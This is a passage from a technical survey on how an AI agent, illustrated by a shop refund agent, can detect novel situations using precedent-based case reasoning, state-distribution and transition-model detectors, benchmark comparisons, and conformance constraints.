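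A designer can also look for gaps before the agent encounters them. Van Woerkom and colleagues translated the model into logical formulas and gave them to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. Z3 finds a situation that no precedent covers, someone supplies the right outcome, and the search starts again with the new precedent included. They tested this on a fictional welfare benefit whose rules they knew, using only conditions with a fixed direction. The procedure ended with a store that covered every possible applicant without contradiction, and 19 precedents were enough to force every outcome.

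### Conflicting precedents

Real precedent stores also contain contradictions. Suppose a clerk refused $120 at 8 days because the customer had already claimed for the same damage, but the record includes only the amount and the number of days. A new request for $150 at 10 days then has at least as strong a case for approval as the $180 precedent and at least as strong a case for refusal as the $120 one, so the precedents require both outcomes.

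A precedent is inconsistent if the store forces the opposite outcome on that precedent's facts, and a store's consistency is the share of its precedents that are consistent. An agent should therefore proceed only when the store forces exactly one outcome. If the store forces no outcome or two opposite ones, the agent should refer the case to a person. When there are two, someone has to correct the records or find the missing fact.

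Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the model to records of 5,873 people charged with crimes in the United States and found that only 8.1% of the records were consistent. The outcome was whether the person reoffended within two years. One record described a 49-year-old woman with a minor charge, no earlier offences and no time in jail, who reoffended. Most other people in the data were younger and had worse records, so this single case forced the outcome "will reoffend" for 4,969 of them.

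This is a harsh test because people who reoffend aren't following a precedent. When van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and earlier offences and relabelled the cases with a simple risk rule, the 907 cases were fully consistent. The model suits records of decisions that people made by a fairly stable rule.

A refund store could still have the same weakness. If the agent mistakenly approves a $5,000 refund at 300 days and stores the result, that record forces approval of nearly every later request, including the $150 request at 40 days that used to raise a flag. An embedding search would seldom retrieve such an extreme record for an ordinary request, but under the result model the record applies to so many requests because it is extreme.

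### The Dutch driving-fitness study

The largest of these tests on real decisions used cases from the Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification, which decides whether applicants are healthy enough to drive. Clear rules settle many applications automatically, and medical experts decide the rest. In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (2024), Nouwens, Borg and Prakken studied 30,584 of the cases that needed an expert.

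They described the cases with 123 dimensions, such as an eyesight score. They set each dimension's direction from its correlation with past decisions, and an expert from the office then corrected the orderings that looked wrong. Almost half of the cases, 14,741, contained free text that they could not order, which left 15,843 for the formal model.

They then tried to predict the experts' decisions on 7,630 test cases. One method copied the decision from the most similar past case, ignoring the direction of each dimension. A combined method used the forced outcome where the store forced exactly one, and similarity everywhere else. The store forced exactly one outcome in 2,926 cases. The combined method agreed with the experts 91.2% of the time, and similarity alone 91.8%. (The paper's abstract calls the combined method the most accurate, but its results give similarity the lead.)

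Both methods used similarity for the other 4,704 cases, so the whole gap comes from the 2,926 forced ones. According to the published counts, the forced outcome was right in 2,742 of these. Leaving aside random tie-breaks, similarity must have been right in 2,785, which is 43 more.

Nouwens and colleagues trace many of the wrong forced outcomes to contradictions in the records. Only 54.5% of the 15,843 usable cases were consistent, because different experts had decided similar cases differently. A single lenient or mistaken decision can force the same outcome on many healthier applicants or on many sicker ones. If each new case instead follows the most similar past case, a bad decision affects only the new cases closest to it. For some other errors, experts at the office found an ordering that was still wrong after the manual check.

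Predicting a decision also differs from flagging a new situation. Suppose the shop's supervisor would approve $150 at 40 days. The nearest precedent is an approval, so similarity predicts the decision correctly, even though no recorded precedent supports it. A detector should flag this case, but doing so would not raise its score in an accuracy test.

The published figures do allow a rough check on whether the missing support was a sign of trouble:

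| Test cases | Number | Similarity agreed with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one outcome forced | 2,926 | 95.2% |
| No outcome or both forced, no free text | 2,047 | 94.1% |
| Free text prevented the formal test | 2,657 | 86.3% |

The first two rows are nearly the same, so in this data the lack of a single forced outcome did little to predict whether the similarity guess would be wrong. Free text was a much better warning sign. The middle row mixes unforced cases with contradictory ones, so it may hide a difference between them. A proper test of the novelty flag would need experts to mark the cases they thought went beyond earlier decisions.

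In informal discussions, staff at the office particularly valued the tool for a different reason, because it showed them inconsistent decisions and changes in their decision-making over time. Similarity alone would not reveal these contradictions, because it does not measure whether one case is stronger than another.

### When the direction of a fact changes

The result model assumes that each dimension favours the same outcome whatever the other facts are. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor gave a well-known counterexample in 1998. Rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. If someone stayed in on a hot, dry day, the model wrongly requires them to stay in on a hot, rainy day.

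The fictional welfare benefit, which helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital, shows how much damage this can do. The hospital must be less than 50 units away if the spouse is an in-patient and at least 50 units away if the spouse is an out-patient, so greater distance doesn't consistently favour either outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested a version with four facts: age, sex, type of patient and distance. A single refusal forced refusal in every possible situation, so no case would have been flagged as novel, and every applicant who qualified counted as a contradiction. When they went back to the full set of facts and removed sex, type of patient and distance, consistency rose to 100%.

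Statistics may not reveal that a fact has no fixed direction. On the full welfare data, one standard method gave distance a coefficient of 0.001 and another gave it −0.01. Both are practically zero, but their signs differ, so the two methods ordered distance in opposite directions. Consistency was 71.1% with the first method and 48.5% with the second. A coefficient that close to zero is a reason to ask an expert whether the fact has a fixed direction.

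The refund agent has a similar weakness. Claims made sooner after an order usually deserve more trust, so the recorded precedents force approval of a $150 damage claim made on the day of the order. If the courier has not yet delivered the parcel, the claim cannot be true. The designer could count days from delivery instead, but only after noticing that a claim made very soon after the order is not always more credible.

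### Facts that nobody listed

Someone also has to choose the dimensions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and unlike in an infinite number of ways, so the hard part is working out which ones matter. It describes a method for training AI systems on cases. Experts name the important dimensions of each case, such as the age of an internet service's users. A language model then writes variants with different ages, and people say what the rule should be in each.

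A shop could use the same method to check its list of dimensions. If supervisors change their decision when a variant adds an account hold, the hold belongs on the list. This method can find only the facts that the experts or the model thought to vary.

Adding a dimension later leaves the old precedents without a value for it. The doctoral thesis *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, 2025), which has the same title as the earlier paper, gives a rule for incomplete records. A precedent restricts a new case only on the dimensions where the precedent has a value. The reasoning is that a fact missing from the old case cannot have helped the winning side, so the new case does not need to match it.

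This default is dangerous for a detector. Suppose the shop starts recording account holds after the headphones refund. That precedent has no value for holds, so it places no restriction on them. When a request arrives from a held account, as in case B, the stored precedents still force approval, even though the system now records the deciding fact.

A gap in the new case can prevent a precedent from covering it. If the precedent records "no hold" and the new record is blank on that point, the precedent does not cover the request and the agent stops. The exception is when the precedent already has the least favourable value. If the shop once approved a refund despite a hold, a blank in the new case does no harm, because no value could make the new claim weaker than the old one.

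A more cautious detector could refuse to rely on any precedent that lacks a value present in the new case. Adding one field would then make every stored precedent unusable until someone filled in that field for the old cases. Nouwens and colleagues filled their blanks automatically with the value most favourable to the driver, because doctors at the office leave a field empty when they find no problem. In a shop where a blank means nobody checked the account, the same method would record unchecked accounts as having no problems.

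None of these rules helps with a fact that has no field. Suppose the shop begins to sell goods for outside sellers, who must approve their own refunds. A claim for $150 at 5 days on such an item matches the headphones precedent on every listed dimension, so the recorded precedents force approval. An embedding of the full request would contain some trace of the seller's name, though it may be too faint to raise an alarm. The two methods miss different things, which is a reason to run both.

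Free text causes trouble for a related reason. "Occasional dizziness" and "fainted once in March" do not lie on a scale, so their strength cannot be compared until someone converts them into values that do. Other formal models need less structure. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) describes one that treats each past case as a set of facts with an outcome and ignores which side each fact favours. However, this model needs a default outcome, which it assigns to any case that no precedent resembles. For a loan office, this could mean an automatic refusal. For a detector, it means that the most novel cases produce an ordinary-looking answer.

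### Overruled precedents

The result model keeps every precedent, so an outcome that the store forces remains forced however many new precedents are added. When the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 10, as in case C, the headphones precedent still forces approval at 12 days. Nothing in the store indicates the change until a supervisor refuses a similar request under the new policy. The store then forces both outcomes, and the agent stops.

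Courts resolve conflicts between precedents by overruling. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) add the time of each decision and the rank of the court that made it to the formal model of precedent. A later decision overrules an earlier one if the earlier case was a relevant precedent, the outcomes were opposite, and the later court had the power to overrule the earlier court. Higher courts have this power over lower ones, and some courts can overrule their own decisions. Overruled cases no longer bind later decisions.

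This works well for the refund window. Suppose the policy team, which outranks everyone else at the shop, enters one invented precedent in which a $1 claim at 11 days was refused. Every later request at 11 days or more has at least as strong a case for refusal, so the precedent forces refusal of them all. It also overrules the headphones precedent, which would have forced approval of the $1 claim. An approval of $100 at 5 days would remain in force because it never covered a claim at 11 days.

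The headphones precedent was also the only support for approving a $150 request at 5 days, which the new policy still allows. As a side effect, that request becomes unforced, and the agent will ask about it until someone records a new approval. A few unnecessary questions are acceptable after a change of policy.

Rank can also limit the damage from the agent's own mistakes. In the English courts on which Di Florio and colleagues model their example, county courts must follow higher courts, but their own decisions bind nobody. A shop could give its agent the same status, so that its approvals stay on file but don't bind later decisions until a person confirms them. In the 2024 paper, a decision also loses its force if the court was unaware of a binding precedent when it decided the case. The same would apply to refunds that the agent approved on the morning of a policy change, before it had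 the new policy.

The date of a decision and the rank of the court can settle other contradictions. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example from trade-secret law. In the first case, the owner had protected the secret but had also disclosed it to outsiders, and the product was easy to reverse-engineer. The owner won. In the second, the owner had disclosed nothing and the other side had used deception, yet the owner lost. A third case combines all of these facts, so the first precedent forces a win for the owner and the second forces a loss. Di Florio and colleagues formalise the principle of following the more recent decision of the higher court. An agent can apply this principle only if each record includes the date of the decision and the authority behind it.

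Many stores lack those fields, and someone would have to work out from memos and emails which precedents no longer hold. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five language models on a version of this task. They gave the models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases, 236 pairs in all, and asked which cases each opinion overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a complete and correct answer 73% of the time. When they named the overruled case and asked the models only to confirm the overruling, GPT-5 did best, at 75%.

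These models are from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the percentages are probably out of date. When an opinion overruled several cases, the models often named only one of them. This error is worth checking for in any model, because the overruled cases it missed would remain binding in a precedent store.

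## Can an agent's current state be compared with the states it has seen?

The result model of precedent requires someone to specify which outcome each fact favours. A detector does not need this information if it checks only whether the agent has often been in similar conditions. It records the agent's state, meaning the conditions at one moment, as a list of numbers, such as the refund amount, the age of the order and the number of open claims on the account. It learns the state distribution, which is how often each combination of these numbers occurs, from a reference period of normal operation. It then gives a new state a high score if that state is unlikely under the distribution.

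A state can be familiar even when no precedent covers the action the agent is considering. If the agent has seen hundreds of $1,800 claims and passed every one to a supervisor, another such claim is familiar, but the agent has no precedent for approving it. A state detector does have the advantage that it can react to a combination of facts nobody wrote a rule about, as long as the system measures those facts.

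### Distance from the usual states

Suppose a detector for the refund agent tracks two features, the refund amount and the price of the item. It standardises both, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Expensive items lead to large refunds, with a correlation of 0.9. One claim is at (1, 1), a fairly large refund for a fairly expensive item. Another is at (1, −1), a fairly large refund for a fairly cheap item. Both are √2 from the average, but the second is much more unusual given the correlation.

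Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its squared form is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the new state, μ is the average state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, this becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − 0.9²)

The claim at (1, 1) scores (1 − 1.8 + 1) / 0.19, or about 1.05. The claim at (1, −1) scores (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 59% of ordinary claims score above 1.05, but only one in 22,000 scores above 20.

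The same formula can flag case B, where the account has a hold, if the hold is one of the features. If one account in 200 has a hold, and the feature is 1 for those accounts and 0 for the rest, a hold scores 199 by itself. But the detector measures rarity, so a gift-wrapping option that one customer in 200 chooses would also score 199, and someone still has to decide which rare facts matter.

In case C, the refund window was 30 days throughout the reference period, so the feature has no variance and Σ has no inverse. Designers usually add a small number to the diagonal of Σ to make it invertible. Any change in the window then produces a very large score, though simply comparing the window with its old value would also detect the change.

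Mahalanobis distance also assumes that ordinary states form a single cloud around the average. If the shop sells mostly $20 phone cases and $500 phones, a $260 refund may be close to the average and score near 0, although the agent has never seen one. Kernel density estimation avoids this assumption by placing a small bump at every recorded state and adding the bumps up. The score is the negative logarithm of the total height at the new state, so a $260 refund would score high. The method needs much more data as the number of features grows, because the recorded states become sparse.

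A third method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a state into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary states, it should rebuild similar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the method scores how unfamiliar a state is by the squared difference between it and its reconstruction. A flexible network can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar states well, in which case the method misses them.

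### Ordinary states, unusual responses

Suppose again that an update makes the payment tool queue refunds it used to pay immediately. If the tool has always queued refunds at weekends, the agent has already seen both the "approved" and "queued" states. A detector that checks each state separately would therefore miss that a refund call on a weekday now leads from "approved" to "queued".

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) uses prediction error to detect changes in dynamics. A model trained on normal operation predicts later observations from earlier ones, and its error is the score. Predicting further ahead can help detect slow drift, but a detector that predicts ten steps ahead takes at least ten steps to detect a change.

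Haider and colleagues added the agent's action to the prediction in 2023. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network m draws several guesses k, and the score is the squared distance from the state that actually followed to the nearest guess:

zₜ = min over m, k of ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ,ᵏ⁾‖²

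The minimum matters when an action has more than one normal result. Suppose a $180 refund call usually lowers the shop's balance by $180, but sometimes the balance doesn't change until the next day. With enough guesses, at least one will be close to each normal result, so both results score low, while a $360 drop scores high. If the model predicted only the average change, both normal results would count as errors.

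The transition model can also be a list of explicit rules. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes an agent that learns rules of the form "in this state, this action has this effect" and reports a novelty when the same rule fails several times in a row. This approach seems to suit business software, where most responses are predictable. The rule "a weekday refund call changes the status to paid" would fail on every call after the update.

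Transition models can miss an unfamiliar state if the environment responds to it in the usual way, as *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) points out for earlier detectors of this kind. An $1,800 refund moves from approved to paid just as a $180 one does, so a transition model could fail to flag case A.

### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

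*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on the same task. The agent had learned to land a simulated spacecraft through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Its state has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and spin, and one for each leg's contact with the ground. At every step, the agent fires one of three engines or does nothing.

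Mittag and colleagues trained the detectors on 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. They then introduced nine kinds of anomaly at step 166, with 20 runs for each kind. They produced five kinds by editing recorded observations and the other four by running the simulation with a live fault.

A detector's scores can drift during a normal run because the agent's situation changes, for example from falling to landing. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later steps of normal runs as anomalous, a detector that measures how quickly nearby trajectories diverge reached an AUROC of 0.812. They therefore compared each score after an anomaly began with the score at the same step of a normal run from the same random seed. This lowered that detector's average AUROC on the real anomalies from 0.901 to 0.539, and PEDM's from 0.935 to 0.874.

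The best detector for each anomaly, by AUROC, was:

| What changed | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate when catching 95% | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Some readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| All readings jump to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
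| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 |
| An engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45 |
| Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 |
| Movements grow gradually larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 |

The window statistics summarise the last few states, for example by their averages and spread. They were best on three kinds of corrupted reading. Density was best when the states themselves moved somewhere unusual, and PEDM was best on every direct change to the lander's movement. Averaged over all nine anomalies, PEDM scored 0.874, window statistics 0.839, density 0.730, the autoencoder 0.705 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649.

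Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a genuine reading from a few steps earlier. PEDM ranked first on the main engine fault, as expected, because it takes into account when the agent fires that engine. However, a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous steps would also have flagged 88% of the normal ones.

PEDM also detected small changes poorly. Its AUROC was only 0.608 when each movement was 15% larger than normal, but it reached 0.927 when the movements were more than twice their normal size.

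PEDM ranked anomalies best but was the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average detection delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on a held-out set of normal steps, and many anomalous steps scored higher than their normal counterparts but still below that threshold. Window statistics had an average delay of 49 steps. For the larger movements, their AUROC was 0.899, close to PEDM's, and they raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

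### Six environments instead of one

A test on one lander and one trained agent is a narrow basis for choosing a detector. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the test to fifteen detectors and six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The main comparison used the four anomalies that could be set up properly in every environment: noise, readings that drop to zero, readings that jump to a new range, and a stuck action.

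Detectors based on transition models again did best, and the new ones scored highest. Mittag and colleagues recommend the simplest version, which uses a single model to predict the next state. It compares each prediction error with the usual error at that step and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Its AUROC was about 0.96, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.827 for Mahalanobis distance.

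Averaging over 20 steps accounted for more of the gain than any other part tested. Adding the agent's action to the model's input raised the AUROC by only 0.010. These agents nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. Including the action might help more for an agent with more varied behaviour.

Density estimation did poorly as the number of features grew. On the lander, which has eight features, it scored 0.816 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.753. On a simulated human body with 45 features, its score fell to 0.666, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.959. A team that chose a detector from the lander results alone could easily pick the wrong one for a state with more features.

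PEDM's average delay fell to 12.5 steps in this study, which set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores. The two studies measured delays on different anomalies, but in the first, PEDM needed at least 115 steps even for the anomaly it caught fastest. However, the lower threshold flags about 5% of normal steps. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 19 steps on average, so a 12.5-step delay is less impressive than it looks.

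The two hardest anomalies, late readings and changes tied to one action, each met the conditions for testing in only two of the six environments. On the lander with late readings, Mahalanobis distance, density and the autoencoder all scored about 0.51, while a simple model that predicts the next state scored 0.688. The wider study therefore confirms that single-state detectors miss certain anomalies, but it provides little evidence about how to detect the hardest ones.

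### Hundreds of statistics or two

Some changes are too small to detect in a single step. A smudge on a robot's camera, for example, distorts every image in a similar way, whereas ordinary sensor noise shifts readings back and forth. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduces DEXTER, a detector for patterns that persist across steps.

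DEXTER takes the last ten states and calculates a large set of statistics for each feature, including the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes these statistics to an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values. A point that is separated from the rest after only a few splits is probably unusual.

In their main tests, Nasvytis and colleagues kept the amount of noise constant but made successive errors resemble each other from a random moment. In the simplest setting, where the agent observes only noise, PEDM performed at chance, while DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 for one pattern of correlation and 0.83 for another.

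PEDM usually did better when the environment changed a lot. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, DEXTER scored 0.76 and PEDM 0.59 after a minor change to the strength of the agent's actions, but after a severe change PEDM scored 0.94 and DEXTER 0.64. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, then asked how many of DEXTER's statistics are necessary. By their count it uses 794 for each feature, and DEEDEE replaces them with two. The first is the average of the values in the window. The second measures how close the latest value is to the others:

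k = s · exp(−d / σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier value in the window, and s and σ are constants that set the scale. DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise. It trained in about two seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics that ignore the order of events can detect a change in correlation. The average probably explains much of it. Ten independent errors mostly cancel out, so their average has a standard deviation about 0.32 times that of a single error. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, far less cancels out, and the figure rises to 0.92. The window averages therefore vary almost three times as much, and a detector can pick up that difference without measuring correlation.

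DEEDEE does not replace a transition model, though. For four of the five severe changes to a simulated robot arm's behaviour, PEDM had an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. In the paper's results, PEDM also beat DEEDEE in one test with correlated noise, by 0.87 to 0.82, although the paper's text reports that DEEDEE won all of those tests.

The six-environment study did not include DEEDEE, but it offers some independent support for using simple statistics. A detector that used only averages, spreads and differences between successive states scored 0.898, against 0.905 for DEXTER, which took more than a thousand times as long to score each step. DEXTER was clearly better in one environment, a swinging two-part arm, where it scored 0.832 against 0.698. A small set of statistics is a sensible place to start, but a slower detector may do better in some environments.

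### The agent changes its own states

An agent's actions help determine its next state, whereas an image classifier has no influence over the next image it receives. A fault can therefore affect everything the agent meets afterwards. This closed-loop problem is why OOD-RL-Bench needed live runs for engine faults. If Mittag and colleagues had only edited the recorded commands, the lander in the recording would have kept flying as though the engine worked.

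The loop also explains why density estimation did best on the stuck engine, although it has no built-in information about engines. The fault pushed the lander into unusual positions, and the density detector reacted to those positions about 45 steps later but could not identify their cause.

The payment tool's update could cause the refund agent to refund the same order twice. A state detector would flag this very unusual state only after the agent had sent the money. A transition model could flag the first call, when the expected confirmation failed to arrive.

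The agent's own decisions can also shift the distribution of states it sees, even when its surroundings stay the same. Suppose it approves late claims too readily and customers start sending more of them. If the shop refits the detector every month on recent states, the detector will come to treat the increase as normal.

Replacing the agent's model can have a similar effect. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, fitted a monitor to normal runs of one small language model and applied it to a different model with the same tools and matched tasks. On the second model, its AUROC for failures was 0.527, and it raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on that model's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A shop that changes its agent's language model would need to collect a new reference period, even if nothing else had changed.

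### What counts as a state for a language-model agent

The detection rates from simulated control do not predict the rates for language-model agents. The lander's eight numbers describe nearly everything relevant to its next movement, its physics is smooth, and each fault starts suddenly at a known step. A refund agent might finish a task in five steps and see only part of a large software environment. However, each detector will miss the same kinds of change in both settings, because these depend on what it measures. For example, a detector that checks one state at a time will miss a change in how the environment responds to an action if the states before and after the action are both familiar.

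Structured fields represent the agent's state better than its full text, because two texts can have nearly the same wording but differ in a decisive fact. For the refund agent, these fields could include the amount, the order's age, any account hold, the policy version, the last tool's status code and the number of times the agent has repeated a call. A system can add telemetry, meaning automatic measurements of a run such as response times and error counts. According to *TraceAegis* (2025), the gateway between an agent and its tools can log each tool's input and output, and the order of the calls, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

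Even a good set of fields leaves out part of the environment's state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the real state may be too large to fit in a single prompt. A tool's reply may also reveal little of what happened. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the environment but may produce no informative output.

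Language models can now serve as transition models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that predicts the environment's next response from the history and the agent's latest action. It covers seven domains, including web browsing, Android apps and software engineering. A detector could compare specific fields of the prediction, such as the refund's status, with the same fields in the real response.

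The agent itself may not notice when its current state differs from those it has seen. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found that many language-model agents overlook unexpected responses from their environment, which is a reason to use a separate detector.

Tests on language-model agents so far mostly measure whether a detector finds failures, not whether it finds new situations. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) described each complete run of two multi-agent systems with 16 features, including length, duration and tool use. On a stock-market assistant, a detector trained only on normal runs classified 96% of test runs correctly.

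That figure probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once. Counts of steps and tools were among the most influential features, so the detector could do well partly by learning the labelling rule. The anomalies it missed included short runs that took the wrong path but had features in the normal range. The dataset's published class counts add up to 4,725 runs, but the stated total is 4,275.

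Dubey's study is closer to the methods tested on the lander, because it scores an agent at every step. It represents each step as 43 to 60 numbers. Of these, 32 come from a crude encoding of the text, and others record the tool, response time, output length and any error. Dubey compared Mahalanobis distance with the summed errors of a network that predicts the next step.

On 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, the learned predictor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than Mahalanobis distance's when at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points higher when at least nine remained. For a refund agent that finishes in a few steps, a simple distance may be nearly as good as a learned predictor.

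On artificial faults, the monitor usually caught agents that repeated themselves but often missed wrong documents and damaged tool results. It did much worse on failures that arose naturally. In 30 high-randomness runs, 11 failed, and the monitor's AUROC for detecting them was between 0.31 and 0.42, below chance. Even after Dubey fitted the monitor to runs with the same level of randomness, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they give no evidence that success on artificial faults carries over to natural ones.

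Dubey also tried fixed checks that recalculated totals from the tools' results and tested whether the agent had made every required call. On one set of runs, the checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so 120 later runs give a fairer test. On those, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

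The checks had an advantage because they used information about what a correct run should contain. Neither the checks nor the monitor can detect a plausible but wrong value from a tool if nothing else in the run contradicts it, so detecting one requires a second source of information.

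## Can broken regularities reveal a situation that otherwise looks ordinary?

Hand-written checks on an agent's totals and tool calls can work well, but someone has to think of each one. A detector can instead search past records for combinations of fields that have stayed nearly constant, then flag a new record in which one of those combinations changes.

Suppose the refund agent's records contain the amount claimed and the price of the item. Both vary from a few dollars to a few thousand, but the difference between them is nearly always close to 0. In case A, a customer claims $1,800 for headphones that cost $180. The records already include claims of $1,800 and items priced at $180, but no claim that exceeds the item's price by $1,620.

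### Relations that stay nearly constant

Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, call a relation of this kind a conformance constraint. It has the form

lb ≤ F(t) ≤ ub

where t is a record, F is a weighted sum of its numerical fields (a "projection"), and lb and ub are the lower and upper bounds. Their main example uses flight records and the projection

F = arrival time − departure time − duration

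with every time in minutes after midnight.

| Flight | Departure | Arrival | Duration on record | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 22 July | 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| 6 June | 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| 19 May | 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| 7 April, overnight | 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1,438 |

The overnight flight itself was ordinary. It took 460 minutes by the clock, two more than its recorded duration. F is off by a full day (1,440 minutes) because the data have no arrival date, so the 06:10 arrival the next morning appears to come before the 22:30 departure. A model trained only on daytime flights can use arrival minus departure as a substitute for duration, but this doesn't work for overnight flights.

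Fariha and colleagues set the bounds four standard deviations either side of the mean. For the four daytime flights, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation σ is about 3.6, so the range runs from roughly −15 to 14 minutes. A record inside the range scores 0. Outside it, the score is

1 − exp(−excess / σ)

where the excess is the distance to the nearer bound. A flight with F = 20 is about 6 minutes over and scores 0.8. The overnight flight is more than 1,400 minutes out, so its score is practically 1.

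The method finds good projections with principal component analysis, which replaces the original fields with uncorrelated weighted sums and ranks these by variance. The low-variance sums are the most useful for this purpose because a narrow range rules out more records, although analysts usually discard them. The method keeps every sum and gives each a weight proportional to 1/log(2 + σ), where σ is the sum's standard deviation. A record's total score is the weighted average of its scores on the individual sums. Mahalanobis distance also reacts strongly to departures in low-variance directions, but conformance constraints give each direction its own tolerated range.

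The projections can be hard to read. On the full flight data, the method found that

0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance

stays close to 0. This blends the clock relation with a second fact, that a plane needs about 0.12 minutes per mile. A companion tool, ExTuNe, helps to find the field responsible for a violation. It replaces one field with its average and counts how many other fields must also change before the violation disappears. The fewer it needs, the more responsible the field.

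Some data follow different relations in different groups, so the method also splits the records by each categorical field with at most 50 values (such as product category) and learns separate constraints for each group.

### Tests on predictions and drift

Fariha and colleagues trained a linear model on daytime flights from 2008 to predict arrival delays. They also learned constraints from the same flights, without using the delays or the model.

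| Flights | Average violation | Mean absolute error of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, training | 0.02% | 18.95 |
| Daytime, new | 0.02% | 18.89 |
| Mixed, new | 8.87% | 38.60 |
| Overnight, new | 27.68% | 80.54 |

The error more than quadrupled on overnight flights. The average violation for these flights is well below 100% because the score averages over all the projections, and an overnight flight leaves many of them intact.

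In a sample of 1,000 mixed flights, every flight with a high violation also had a large prediction error. A few flights with low violations also had large errors. A storm could cause such an error, because a plane that leaves and lands three hours late still satisfies the clock relation.

Another experiment used 36 readings from body sensors worn by 15 people. A classifier learned to identify each person from data recorded while they were lying, sitting or standing. As Fariha and colleagues mixed in more data from walking and running, violations rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of 0.99. This correlation doesn't show that the score can pick out the individual records that the classifier got wrong, because violations and accuracy both depend on how much unfamiliar data is in the batch.

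The drift experiments are better evidence for the separate constraints. Each person began with one activity, and then one person after another switched to a different one. With separate constraints, the average violation grew as more people switched. A single set of constraints learned for the whole group did not detect the gradual change, because the group was still doing a similar mix of activities. A single set could also miss a change in a shop where customers usually return shoes after 5 days and phones after 20, if they began returning shoes after 20 days and phones after 5.

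The method tracked the true amount of drift in all 16 synthetic datasets with known drift. A competing method that discarded the high-variance components and had no separate constraints for groups missed the drift in three of them. Another, which kept only the high-variance components, registered noise as drift.

### What the soundness result covers

The paper also proves that conformance constraints can be a sound and complete test for "unsafe" records. A record is unsafe if two models of the permitted type both fit the training data exactly but give different answers for that record.

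In a refund version of one of the paper's examples, a shop has paid claims of $100, $200 and $300 in full, all from accounts without a hold. One model pays whatever the customer claims. A second does the same but deducts $50 if the account has a hold. Both fit all three records, but they disagree about the first claim from a held account. The records don't show which model is right, so that claim is unsafe. The claim also breaks the constraint "hold = 0", which every earlier record satisfied.

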